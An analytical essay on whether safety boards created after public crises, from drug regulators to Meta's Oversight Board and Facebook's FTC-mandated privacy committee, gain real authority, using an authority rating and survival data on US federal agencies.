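# Safety bodies created after public crises: how to judge whether they will gain real authority

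## What these bodies are and how to measure their authority

A reactive safety body is a committee, council, board or office that a company or government sets up after a public crisis to prevent a repeat. Drug regulators, social media platforms and AI companies all have them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its Drug Safety Oversight Board (DSB) in 2005, after the painkiller Vioxx left the market. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board through a trust. The Board rules on individual content decisions and advises on policy.

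Safety bodies created after public crises tend to look alike when they are announced, with respected members, a statement of purpose and some promise of independence, but what happens to them afterwards varies enormously. Google closed an external advisory council on AI in 2019, one week after announcing it (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that OpenAI's board formed in May 2024, by contrast, can now halt the release of a model. The question for any new body is whether it will gain real authority, which means control over decisions, money and its own survival.

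A body's founder is the company or government that creates it. The founding document is whatever sets out the body's powers, whether a charter, law, contract or just an announcement.

### Four forms

An external advisory council draws its members from outside the organisation that founded it. TikTok filled its Content Advisory Council with experts in technology, policy and health, and Twitter had a council of 100 organisations that dealt with issues including hate speech, child exploitation and self-harm, until Elon Musk dissolved it. Okereke (2025) mentions both in *Examining the Autonomy of Social Media Content Moderation Oversight Boards*. Such councils are usually advisory, so the founder is free to ignore their conclusions. But an outside body can also be a separate legal entity with a contract that binds the company, which Schuett and colleagues think is much harder to arrange for a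 body inside it. They also expect few companies to agree to such a contract, since it would reduce their power; Meta's Oversight Board is the main exception.

A committee of a company's directors starts much closer to power than an advisory council, because the board can replace senior executives and a council cannot. Its weak point is knowledge, since many directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them. The full board can also usually take back whatever authority it has delegated to the committee.

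An internal team is made up of employees, who hear things early and know how the company works. But senior management can disband the team at any time, and members who oppose a profitable plan have little protection. Such a team can still have influence, though this depends on good relations with the people in charge. For example, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which oversees the AI company's human rights policy, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

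An office created by law gets its task from legislation, so closing it requires changing the law. One example is the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) of the European Medicines Agency, which has assessed the risks of marketed drugs since 2012. A body founded by a government does not necessarily belong in this class. The DSB began as an internal board of the FDA, which made it closer to an internal team.

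### Why founders create them

Founders usually say they create these bodies for their expertise, and often that is a real reason. A social media company may know little about suicide prevention, and when mistakes have serious consequences, a second check is worth having even if it duplicates the first.

Founders also want the public to trust them again. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, traces Meta's Board to a growing perception that the company held great power over speech without being accountable for it. Price and Price, in *Building Legitimacy in the Absence of the State*, say more directly that Meta created the Board to try to strengthen the legitimacy of its platforms.

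Okereke raises the suspicion that Facebook set up the Board to prevent government regulation, though she treats this as unclear. A body can also relieve its founder of awkward choices while the founder gives up little power. Brookings' *Facebook's Oversight Board makes an imperfect case for private governance* describes Facebook giving the Board the final say on tough cases while keeping the more consequential power to decide its content policies.

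Protection from liability is the least advertised motive for creating a safety body. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed that organisations need No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them, and they put safety departments and programmes in the same class. They also noted that when a plan fails, managers can use economic forecasts to show investors that their procedures were prudent. An organisation can likewise cite its safety committee in court as evidence that it acted prudently.

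One founder can have all of these motives at once. A company's lawyers may want a defence in court, while its press office wants a headline and its engineers want somebody to escalate to. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes intentionally and sometimes without anyone planning it. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, found that some large US corporations that announced share buyback programmes under outside pressure carried them out, while others left them largely symbolic.

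So the founder's sincerity is a poor guide to whether a body will gain authority. It is harder to check than the body's powers, it differs between departments, and it doesn't settle the outcome. Douek writes that Meta's Board exists "at the whim of its creator", but also that it won reforms activists had sought for years without success.

### What happens when the crisis passes

Founders give these bodies their powers while the public is paying attention, but that attention fades. The classic account of this is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which argues that American public attention to most domestic problems moves through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". The stages vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

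1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be once the public takes an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events. The public wants to hear that leaders can solve the problem quickly, and leaders oblige.
3. People gradually realise the cost of significant progress. Solving the problem takes a lot of money, and it also takes sacrifices from groups that benefit from the present arrangement. Downs's example is smog, which comes in large part from cars that millions of people want to keep driving.
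4. Intense interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others are simply bored. By now another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals. The institutions founded during the enthusiasm remain, however, and Downs thought that they "almost always persist" and often have some effect.

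Downs limited the cycle to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. A dangerous side effect of a popular drug and a harmful feature of a popular app both fit that description fairly well.

Downs was writing about public policy, but the timing he described also applies to company committees. Founders create reactive safety bodies in the second stage, when promises are easy to make. The sacrifices needed to keep those promises become clear in the third. A body's first disagreement, meaning the first known time it opposes something the founder wants to do, may therefore come after public attention has begun to fade.

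The claim about persistence holds better for the overall level of activity than for individual bodies. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 organisational changes in the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity. In seven of the twelve areas that could be compared with opinion polls, activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the decade after. Activity did not fall back to its old level afterwards, which supports Downs, but the bodies themselves were often replaced. The paper distinguishes maintenance (the body carries on with the same task), termination (it closes and nothing replaces it) and succession (a new body takes over a similar task). Succession typically followed a burst of foundings. In commerce, replacements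 made up 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s.

Peters and Hogwood suspect, however, that issues driven by outside events such as wars follow a different course, because a war can continue after the public loses interest. The organisations they studied also had laws, staff and budgets behind them. A company's advisory council may have none of these, so there is little reason to assume it will last as a federal bureau does.

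A body can also be powerless from the start, even if it has a charter, a chair and regular meetings. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means that an organisation keeps its formal structure separate from its actual work. In Meyer and Rowan's account, it begins when organisations adopt a structure that outsiders expect, in order to look legitimate. The structure then gets in the way of the daily work. The organisation avoids close inspection because it would only put that conflict on record. Goals stay vague, professionals make the real choices out of managers' sight, and data on results disappear. Outsiders such as government agencies and boards of trustees often accept the structure at face value because that is easier for them too. Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith involved is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may even be the best way to get people to try.

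Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call that gap policy–practice decoupling and argue that a second gap, means–ends decoupling, has become more common and more consequential. With means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy, but the policy has little to do with its goal. A safety committee would have the first gap if its charter promised a review before every launch but products launched without one. It would have the second if it reviewed every launch but the products harmed as many people as before. Bromley and Powell expect organisations with the second gap to become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and often divert resources from their core goals. Douek's main complaint about measurement at Meta's Board concerns the second gap, because the Board tracks whether Meta implements its recommendations but not whether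 users are better off.

### The authority rating

The authority rating scores a body from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: decision rights, budget and continuity. Decision rights are the body's powers to settle a matter, which range from requiring others to answer its advice to stopping a product. Budget measures who controls the money. Continuity measures how hard it is for the founder to close the body, starve it of resources or replace it. The top level of continuity requires an outside enforcer, meaning a regulator, court, attorney general or buyer that can penalise the founder for ignoring or closing the body. The scales draw on design choices that Schuett and colleagues discuss, but the levels and numbers are not theirs.

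| Level | Decision rights | Budget | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The body gives advice. The founder owes it no reply. | The body has no money of its own. | The founder can close or replace the body at will. |
| 1 | The founder must answer the advice in public, but may reject it. | The founder sets the budget each year and can cut it. | The founder can close the body alone, but only by a formal public step such as amending a published charter. |
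| 2 | The body can delay a product or decision. The founder can overrule it in the end. | The founder has pledged money for several years and can let the pledge lapse. | Closure needs the consent of people whom the founder cannot simply dismiss, but no outsider can enforce this. |
| 3 | The body can block a product or decision, and the founder has no override. | The body has money that the founder cannot withdraw, for example in an irrevocable trust. | An outside enforcer can penalise the founder for closing, starving or replacing the body. |

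A body at level 0 or 1 on decision rights is still advisory, though at level 1 the founder can reject its advice only in public. Override clauses separate level 2 from level 3. Schuett and colleagues describe a possible contract that would let a company's directors overturn an ethics board's decision by the same voting majority the board had reached, and a body with that contract would get a 2. The size of the budget doesn't affect the funding score, so a rich body that depends on a yearly grant gets a 1. A body gets a 3 on continuity if someone other than the founder can make it hard to close, even if a legislature could still repeal the law behind it.

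A decision-rights rating also has to be tied to a specific type of decision. Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual posts but only advises on policy, so a single rating for both would mislead.

The same Board shows why decision rights and continuity need separate scales. Schuett and colleagues call its decisions binding, and in 2023 knew of no other ethics board with that power. Douek says the decisions technically bind no one and have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. These descriptions conflict on a single scale of authority, but they are much easier to reconcile if the first is mostly about what the Board may decide and the second about how long the arrangement will last.

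The ratings are ordinal. A 2 is more than a 1, but the step from 0 to 1 need not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3, so their sum is not meaningful. Suppose one body can block any release but has no money and no protection from closure (3, 0, 0), while another has a right to a public answer, a yearly budget and a published charter (1, 1, 1). Both add up to 3, but this total hides that the first may lose its veto the first time it uses it, while the second will probably still have its modest influence next year.

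Each body gets two sets of ratings, one for its founding and one for its latest known state. The founding ratings are based only on the founding document. The later ratings are also based on conduct, so a right that the founder has openly disregarded no longer counts in full. When the evidence falls between two levels, the body gets the lower one.

A body can have high ratings and still be ineffective. The ratings can reveal policy–practice decoupling, when later ratings fall below what the charter promised, but not means–ends decoupling, so a body with three 3s could still regularly block the wrong things.

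### Candidate predictors

Seven features might tell in advance which bodies will gain authority and keep it. They stand here in alphabetical order, which implies no ranking.

- Access to information. An outside body depends largely on what the founder chooses to share, and Schuett and colleagues note that a company can withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents.
- Control of membership. It matters who picks the first members, who picks their successors and who can remove them. Critics whom Okereke cites worry that members chosen by Facebook would feel some loyalty to it.
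- A fixed place in the decision process. If a product cannot launch until it has passed the body, nobody has to remember to consult it. A body that meets only when the founder calls is easy to leave out.
- Funding. A founder that pays directly can use the money as leverage over decisions.
- Legal basis. The body may rest on a statute, a contract, a company charter or nothing more than a blog post.
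- An outside enforcer. This is separate from legal basis, because a contract between a company and a body of its own making may be perfectly valid and still have nobody willing to sue over it.
- Repeated crises. Downs observed that an issue which was once prominent can recapture public interest from time to time. A second scandal might bring a neglected body new powers, or it might convince everyone that the body had failed.

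Some of these features overlap with the rating itself. Funding appears in both, and an outside enforcer is part of the definition of level 3 on continuity. Saying that a body has a secure budget because its funding is secure would be circular. The two dates help avoid this, because a feature present at the founding can count as a predictor of later ratings on the other scales. For instance, one can check whether bodies that started with protected money later won stronger decision rights. Repeated crises are the exception because they come after the founding, so a forecaster on the day of the announcement can only guess at them.

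## Starting from the record: how often such bodies survive

A sensible starting point for a forecast about a new safety body is how long similar bodies have lasted. The fullest records cover US federal agencies, because the government's official directory has an appendix of agencies that have closed since 1933. Most of these agencies had nothing to do with a safety scandal, but some began in a crisis, and all had founders, or founders' successors, who could turn against them.

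### Kaufman's count and Lewis's count

Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the agencies in the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. About 15 percent of the 1923 group had disappeared, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. In all, he looked at 421 agencies, of which 27 had closed.

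Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different answer. He gathered data on the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and followed each one from its founding. Of 426 agencies, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. (The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent.)

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He worked from two lists fifty years apart, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 was on neither. If agencies dating from 1924 had a 3.8 percent risk of closing each year, the average in Lewis's data, about 85 percent of them would have closed by 1973, and Kaufman's lists would have missed all of those closures. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, quote his admission that the selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". He also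 left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close.

Some of the gap may be real, though. Many of Kaufman's agencies performed core functions of the state, which change slowly. Lewis also concedes that agencies from before 1933 may have been more durable than later ones, because Congress was more likely to have created them by law. Lewis's method is still the better guide for a newly announced body, because it follows agencies from the day they were founded and includes those that failed early.

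Lewis counts an agency as closed if the government abolished it outright or gave it a new name, a new location in the government and new functions. Usually another agency takes over the work, which Peters and Hogwood call succession. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. So although 59 percent of the organisations ended, the government gave up a much smaller share of their tasks.

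The main danger Lewis identified was a change of power. An agency's risk of closing was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office at its founding. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the founding and the other party now controlled both. Companies also get new chief executives and new owners, and a new owner dissolved Twitter's council.

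### When the risk is highest

Anthony Downs wrote that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". If so, a safety body is most likely to die right after its launch. Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk peaks later.

In their model, politicians do not know at first whether a new agency is any good. They learn this only from occasional bad events, when the agency either bungles its task or acts against the wishes of the politicians who created it. Each event costs them something. They keep a running total of these losses and subtract what an average agency would have cost them by then:

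S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Here Z(t) is the total loss after t years, and λ is the average agency's loss per year. The politicians close the agency the first time S(t) passes a threshold. They set that threshold above the cost of closing the agency because closure is practically irreversible, so it is worth waiting for more evidence. Losses take time to build up, so the risk of closure starts near zero. It rises as it becomes clear which agencies are bad, then falls once most of the survivors are good.

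Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones. In the raw figures, the risk of closing started low and peaked at about five years. When they estimated each year separately, the odds of closing in year five were about twice those in year one, but the difference is barely significant at the 10 percent level. The timing of the peak is also uncertain, because they put it at five years in their abstract and at twelve in their conclusion, and their separate estimate for year two is about as high as for year five.

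A late peak could have other causes. The coalition that founded an agency is often still in power for the first few years and can protect it. Carpenter and Lewis found the same pattern after controlling for changes of party, but they had no data to test whether agencies become more expensive to run as they age.

For safety bodies, the mechanism matters more than the exact year. A founder learns what it has created from events such as a first disagreement, so a body that has had two quiet years has not been tested much. The cost of closure also matters. Closing a federal agency is expensive in the short run because staff must be relocated or given severance pay, and Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government's budget deficit was large. A company can close an advisory council for almost nothing. On their model, that lowers the threshold for closure,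 so closure should come sooner.

### Agencies that began in a crisis

In this literature, the closest match to safety bodies created after crises is the group of organisations that the US government set up during the Great Depression. Boin and colleagues followed all 63 federal organisations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Nineteen of them (30 percent) lasted five years or less, and just over half lasted more than ten. Sixteen (25 percent) still existed in 2007, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

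Political opponents closed very few of these organisations. Democrats had founded them, and 83 percent of those that closed did so under a Democratic president and Congress. In Lewis's data the figure for Democrats was only 45 percent. Some organisations had run out of work. The eight that provided relief from poverty and unemployment lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. That explanation is a little less reassuring for a safety body, because its founder can declare the problem solved when it isn't.

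Boin and colleagues also found that organisations headed by a board or commission were more likely to close in their early years than those headed by a single administrator, but less likely to close after about six and a half years. Organisations that were formally independent of other agencies were also more likely to close early on, and less likely to after about five and a half years. The sample of 63 organisations from a single presidential term is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, most reactive safety bodies are boards or committees, and a forecaster should not assume that this form protects them in their early years.

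### From a yearly risk to a chance of survival

If a body has the same risk r of closing every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. Lewis's data contain 251 closures over 6,550 agency-years, where one agency-year is one agency existing in one calendar year. Dividing closures by agency-years gives a yearly risk of 3.8 percent, so the chance of surviving five years is 0.962⁵, or 82 percent.

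That is probably too optimistic for a young body, because old agencies that are no longer in much danger contribute many years to the total and pull the average risk down. Boin and colleagues report that 54 percent of the New Deal organisations lasted no more than twelve years, as did 49 percent of Lewis's agencies. A constant risk of 3.8 percent a year would close only 37 percent of agencies in twelve years, and it takes about 5.5 percent a year to reach 49 percent. Of the New Deal organisations, 30 percent closed within five years, a rate of about 7 percent a year.

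| Yearly risk | Basis | Survives 2 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | Agencies created 1946–1997, average over all ages | 93% | 82% | 68% |
| 5.5% | The same agencies, first twelve years | 89% | 75% | 57% |
| 7% | New Deal organisations, first five years | 86% | 70% | 48% |
| 20% | An invented figure, for comparison | 64% | 33% | 11% |

The 7 percent row allows a rough check of the method. Although it is based only on the first five years, it predicts that 48 percent of the New Deal organisations would last ten years, and just over half did.

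The choice among the first three rates makes little difference over two years but a large difference over ten. For a new body that resembles a federal agency, a reasonable starting estimate is a 70 to 75 percent chance of lasting five years, before considering anything specific to the body.

### What protected agencies from closure

The first adjustment to that figure is for insulation, meaning features that limit political leaders' control over an agency. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer, though by very different amounts depending on the feature.

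Exemption from White House budget review made one of the largest differences. The Office of Management and Budget normally reviews agencies' budget requests before Congress sees them. Agencies exempt from that review had a nearly 60 percent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 percent for the others. Agencies required to balance appointments between the parties were more than twice as likely to last that long as agencies without such a rule. Agencies based in statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive fifty years than those the executive had created by itself. Fixed terms for leaders made much less difference. Agencies with them had a 35 percent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25 percent for those without, and the statistical evidence for this effect was the weakest of all.

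Commissions without such protection did badly. Other things equal, agencies with a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to survive fifty years. But commissions that combined fixed terms with party balance were substantially more durable than other agencies.

Part of the reason is that a president cannot abolish a statutory agency without Congress. Lewis also argues that insulated agencies stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. As evidence, he points out that agencies with fixed terms and party balance lasted longer, even though those features do little to make closure harder. But he had no measure of the agencies' policies, so he had to assume that insulation had this effect on them. Politicians may also insulate the agencies they care about most, and those agencies might have survived anyway. Lewis controlled for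 an agency's function and for political conditions at its founding, which reduces that worry but doesn't remove it.

The New Deal evidence gives less support to the idea that good design secures survival. Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of a basis in law once they accounted for other features. They also found no significant effect of sunset clauses, which set a date for an organisation to end. Some organisations outlived that date. With only 63 cases, they could easily have missed a real effect. They conclude that no combination of design features guarantees survival and that founders would do better to design for adaptation.

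Insulation also protects a body only from the party it is aimed at. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on the effects of new technology, belonged to the legislative branch, so the president's budget office had no say over its budget requests. Congress created it in 1972 and closed it in 1995, after Republicans had won a majority. The Republican leadership presented the closure as a way to save money. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office for expanding into areas beyond its original charter, such as health care. The office was protected from the president but not from Congress, which had created it and funded it. A company council is similarly exposed, from its first day, to the company that creates and funds it.

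### What does not carry over to company councils

None of these studies includes the sort of body that companies most often create. Lewis left out advisory commissions, and so did the later studies that used his data. He also left out offices too small for the government's directory. The survival rates therefore describe organisations with staff and a job to carry out. Congress created 42 percent of them by statute, and closing those usually took another law. A council that a company set up with only a blog post has no such protection, so its risk of closure should be higher than any in the first three rows of the table. How much higher is a guess, and the 20 percent row shows how much the chance of survival depends on that guess.

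Companies also disappear more often than governments do. Daepp, Hamilton, West and colleagues examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies*, and found a typical half-life of about a decade, whatever the company's age. Suppose a council has a 57 percent chance of lasting ten years if its company does, and the company has a 50 percent chance of lasting that long. The council's overall chance is then about 28 percent. This estimate is too low for a council at one of the largest technology companies, which are not typical of listed firms, but it is more relevant to a young AI company.

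Company councils can also close without any public record. Federal agencies that close are listed in a published appendix, but a company has no duty to keep such a list and can let a council lapse by not calling the next meeting. Anyone who counts only announced closures will overestimate how many councils survive. The agency studies have a milder version of this problem. Carpenter and Lewis do not count an agency as closed if politicians have only cut its budget until it can do nothing. They argue that such cases are rare and often end in formal closure anyway. There is less reason to expect a formal closure for company councils. A forecaster should therefore look for recent activity, such as a meeting, a report or a new member, before counting a council as alive.

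The hardest cases to count are the crises that produced no body at all. A company can respond to a scandal by changing the product, paying a fine or waiting for attention to move on, and then there is nothing to follow. This matters most to someone who starts from the scandal and asks whether it will lead to lasting oversight. If half of all serious scandals led to a new body, and 75 percent of those bodies lasted five years, only about 38 percent of scandals would have a living body to show for it five years later. (The first of these numbers is invented, since nobody can look it up in a register of bodies.)

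Missing cases can also distort comparisons among the bodies that were created. Suppose a company creates a safety body either because its managers want one or because outsiders force it to. Nearly all the unforced bodies will then have willing managers. If willing managers also help a body survive, the unforced bodies will do fairly well, and outside pressure will look less useful than it is. Companies with unwilling managers and no outside pressure would correct this impression, but they never created a body.

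## Checking whether anyone outside can enforce the promise

Individual cases show more about how outside pressure works than survival rates, which reveal little about it. A body with few powers can get companies to comply if they expect someone else to punish them for ignoring it. Even a court order may not help a body much if nobody is able or willing to enforce it.

### The Dunlop Committee

Before 1963, drug companies in Britain could sell a new medicine without convincing any independent body that it was safe or effective. According to Social Audit, Parliament and the public realised this only after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects and was withdrawn in December 1961.

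In April 1963 the government announced an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1963). People called it the Dunlop Committee after its chairman, the Edinburgh physician Sir Derrick Dunlop. Before a new drug entered clinical trials, the committee advised on whether the toxicity tests were adequate. It then advised on whether the trials were adequate before the drug went on general sale, and collected data on adverse effects afterwards.

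No law required companies to submit anything. The scheme relied on a promise from the two trade associations, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry and the Proprietary Association of Great Britain, that their members would seek the committee's advice on every new drug and would not test or sell one against that advice.

Companies did submit their drugs. The committee received 791 new submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969, 714 in 1970 and 554 in the first eight months of 1971, according to Hansard (1972). That is about three every working day. The Spectator's *Living with Drugs* described the committee's members in 1966 as unpaid practising physicians.

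They also followed its advice on drugs already in use. In 1972 Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health, told Parliament about the cases his department had specially referred to the committee and its successor, including oral contraceptives and the antibiotic streptomycin. The committees had recommended limits on sale, new warnings and narrower uses, and companies had carried out every recommendation. But in five years the committees had never recommended withdrawing any of these products completely. So the perfect record covers fairly mild requests, and it comes from a minister with an interest in the scheme looking good. Joseph added that companies had withdrawn some products voluntarily after informal talks with the committee's staff, though nobody had counted these withdrawals.

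The most obvious reason companies complied is that a law was on its way. In the same answer that announced the committee, the government said it was reviewing drug law "with a view to legislation". A company that defied the committee would have given ministers an argument for a strict law, and the whole industry would have suffered. That probably explains why the trade associations mattered so much. One company could gain from defiance while its competitors shared the harm, and an association can put pressure on a member in a way that a competitor can't.

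Companies had other reasons to cooperate, however. The committee could write directly to doctors and dentists about a drug's possible adverse effects, so a company that ignored it risked losing prescriptions. Companies also didn't want to sell another drug as harmful as thalidomide. And *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes a cooperative relationship between the British government and domestic drug makers throughout this period. A single case is not enough to separate the effect of a threatened law from the effects of these other reasons.

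The Medicines Act became law in October 1968. It required companies to get a certificate before testing a drug on people and a licence before selling one, and to show that a drug was effective, not only safe. On 1 September 1971, a statutory Committee on Safety of Medicines replaced Dunlop's committee. The government gained the power to refuse a licence and had a full-time scientific staff to review companies' data, but the new committee still only advised. Submissions fell from about 69 a month in the first eight months of 1971 to about 37 a month in the last four. Parliament's figures don't explain the drop, though some companies may have hurried to file under the old rules.

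The authority rating is hard to apply to the Dunlop Committee because the government founded it, but companies made the decisions it wanted to influence. Judged on its founding announcement alone, the committee gets 0 for decision rights, since no company had a duty even to answer it, and 0 for continuity, since ministers had set it up without a statute. In practice, the trade associations' promise gave it something close to a veto over new drugs. But any company could have ended that by breaking the promise, and no court would have stopped the company.

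### Corporate integrity agreements

American health authorities use a more explicit threat. When a drug company settles a fraud case, it often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG). The company promises to run a compliance programme, and in exchange the office agrees not to exclude it from federal health programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid. Those programmes stop paying for an excluded company's products. The number of agreements with drug and device makers varies a lot from year to year, and Skadden's *HHS-OIG Year in Review* (2020) counted two in 2018 and eight in 2019.

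Pfizer's 2009 agreement, for example, was part of a $2.3 billion settlement over the illegal promotion of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. It ran for five years, which HHS-OIG gives as the typical term. Pfizer had to keep a compliance officer and a compliance committee of senior managers. Its board's audit committee had to review the compliance programme every year and certify that it was effective. Senior executives had to certify that their own departments complied.

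HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements* sets out the other main terms, which are standard. A company must hire an independent review organisation to check its work every year, run a confidential channel for employees to report problems, and send the office annual reports. If it misses certain duties, it owes penalties in amounts the agreement fixes in advance, so the office doesn't have to prove how much harm the lapse caused.

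A material breach is more serious, because the office can then exclude the company for the breach alone. Arnold & Porter (2014) list several such breaches, including not using the review organisation, not responding to a demand for penalties, and the board not passing its resolution on compliance. A compliance committee under such an agreement gets a 3 on continuity for as long as the agreement lasts, even if it can't block any decisions, because the office could punish the company for closing it. After the agreement ends, the company is free to close the committee.

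HHS-OIG does carry out its threat to exclude small providers. In January 2021 it excluded one provider's owners, who owed $1,322,500 in penalties for failing to repay overcharges their reviewer had found, and who then ignored a notice of material breach. It had excluded a home health company for breach in August 2020. In 2014 it reached a five-year exclusion agreement with Church Street Health Management, a chain of children's dental clinics whose corporate predecessor had signed an integrity agreement four years earlier. HHS-OIG alleged repeated material violations.

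Large drug companies are in a different position. A legal analysis on Mondaq argues that exclusion of a drug or device company "virtually never happens", because patients would lose access to its products. But it says the threat still works earlier, because a company facing an indictment that could lead to exclusion will accept a settlement largely on the government's terms, as long as exclusion is not one of them. If that is right, the government has most of its leverage before the company signs, because afterwards the company knows that the government would rather not use exclusion, its heaviest penalty.

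Pfizer's record is consistent with this. The company signed three integrity agreements between 2004 and 2018 without losing access to federal programmes. The first came after a subsidiary pleaded guilty over the promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin. In 2009, the year of the second, prosecutors said Pfizer had been promoting Bextra illegally while it was negotiating the 2004 settlement. The third followed a case about payments to a charity that covered patients' drug costs.

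This is evidence that an integrity agreement does not reliably prevent further misconduct, but we can't tell from it how often companies reoffend. Pfizer is famous partly because it faced repeated cases. A company under an agreement also has more people checking it, so investigators may find offences that would have stayed hidden elsewhere. The 2018 case had little to do with the sales practices that the 2009 agreement was mainly meant to fix, so the agreement may even have worked on those practices.

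### The privacy committee on Facebook's board

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order. In 2019 its commissioners voted three to two to approve a settlement with a $5 billion penalty. This was a record for a technology company, though ETCentric's *Facebook Agrees to Record FTC Fine, Extensive Oversight* (2019) notes that Facebook's annual revenue was $56 billion.

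The settlement also changed how Facebook's board works. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), whose terms took effect in April 2020, required the company to create an independent privacy committee of directors who were not executives or employees and who understood privacy and compliance. The committee meets at least four times a year, and management must brief it each quarter on the state of the privacy programme and material risks.

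Most of the drafting effort went into who could appoint and remove the members. A separate nominating committee, also of independent directors, has the sole authority to recommend people for the privacy committee or for removal from it. The full board cannot act without its recommendation. To remove a member from the board for good-faith work on privacy, shareholders with at least two-thirds of the voting power must agree. The same threshold applies if the company invents another reason in order to get round the rule. Facebook had to write this into its certificate of incorporation and may not change it while the order lasts. (In its announcement the FTC described the threshold as a supermajority of the board, but the order's text refers to shareholders.)

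The two-thirds threshold mattered because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled a little under 60 percent of the votes in 2019. Under a simple majority, he could have removed a troublesome director alone. But the rule does not cover re-election, and his majority still elects every director, including those on the nominating committee.

An outside assessor gives the committee information that does not come from management. Facebook selects the assessor, but a majority of the committee and an FTC official must both approve the choice. Facebook cannot dismiss the assessor without the committee's consent. Every two years for twenty years, the assessor must test whether the privacy programme works, identify gaps, and explain the evidence, without relying primarily on what managers say. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without management, and the FTC receives each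 full assessment. The chief executive must also certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies.

All this gives the committee good information and strong protection, but no power over products. Facebook must carry out a privacy review before it launches or changes any product, but its own staff do that review, and the order gives the committee no right to stop a launch. At its founding, the committee therefore rates 3 on decisions about the assessor, which it can block, and 0 on decisions about products. Its budget rating is 0 because the order sets aside no money for it. Its continuity rating is 3 because the FTC and the Justice Department can go to court if Facebook closes it.

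In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then renamed Meta, had not fully complied. The FTC's three commissioners voted unanimously to open a proceeding to tighten the order. According to the FTC (2023), the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and these were broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The FTC also alleged that some app developers had kept access to users' private data until mid-2020, after Facebook had promised to cut it off, and that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could contact on its Messenger Kids app.

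These allegations differ in how much they reflect on the privacy committee. The Messenger Kids problem ended in mid-2019, before the order took effect, and the developer access ended within a few months of that date. Only the weaknesses in the privacy programme clearly date from the committee's period, and they are the hardest to judge. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2023) points out that the FTC redacted so much of the public document that readers can't tell what the assessor found. The assessor had to discuss material risks with the committee every quarter, so its members presumably knew of the main ones, but outsiders can't tell how hard they pressed management to act.

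The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given a veto over launches to the outside assessor rather than to the committee of directors that the FTC's own order had created.

Meta called the action a "political stunt", as JD Supra (2023) reported, and promised to fight it. In its formal reply, Meta argued that the FTC could not modify a consent order without the company's consent, and that only the court that had approved the settlement had jurisdiction over it. If the first argument is right, the FTC could tighten the terms only by bringing a new case, while Meta could still agree to looser ones.

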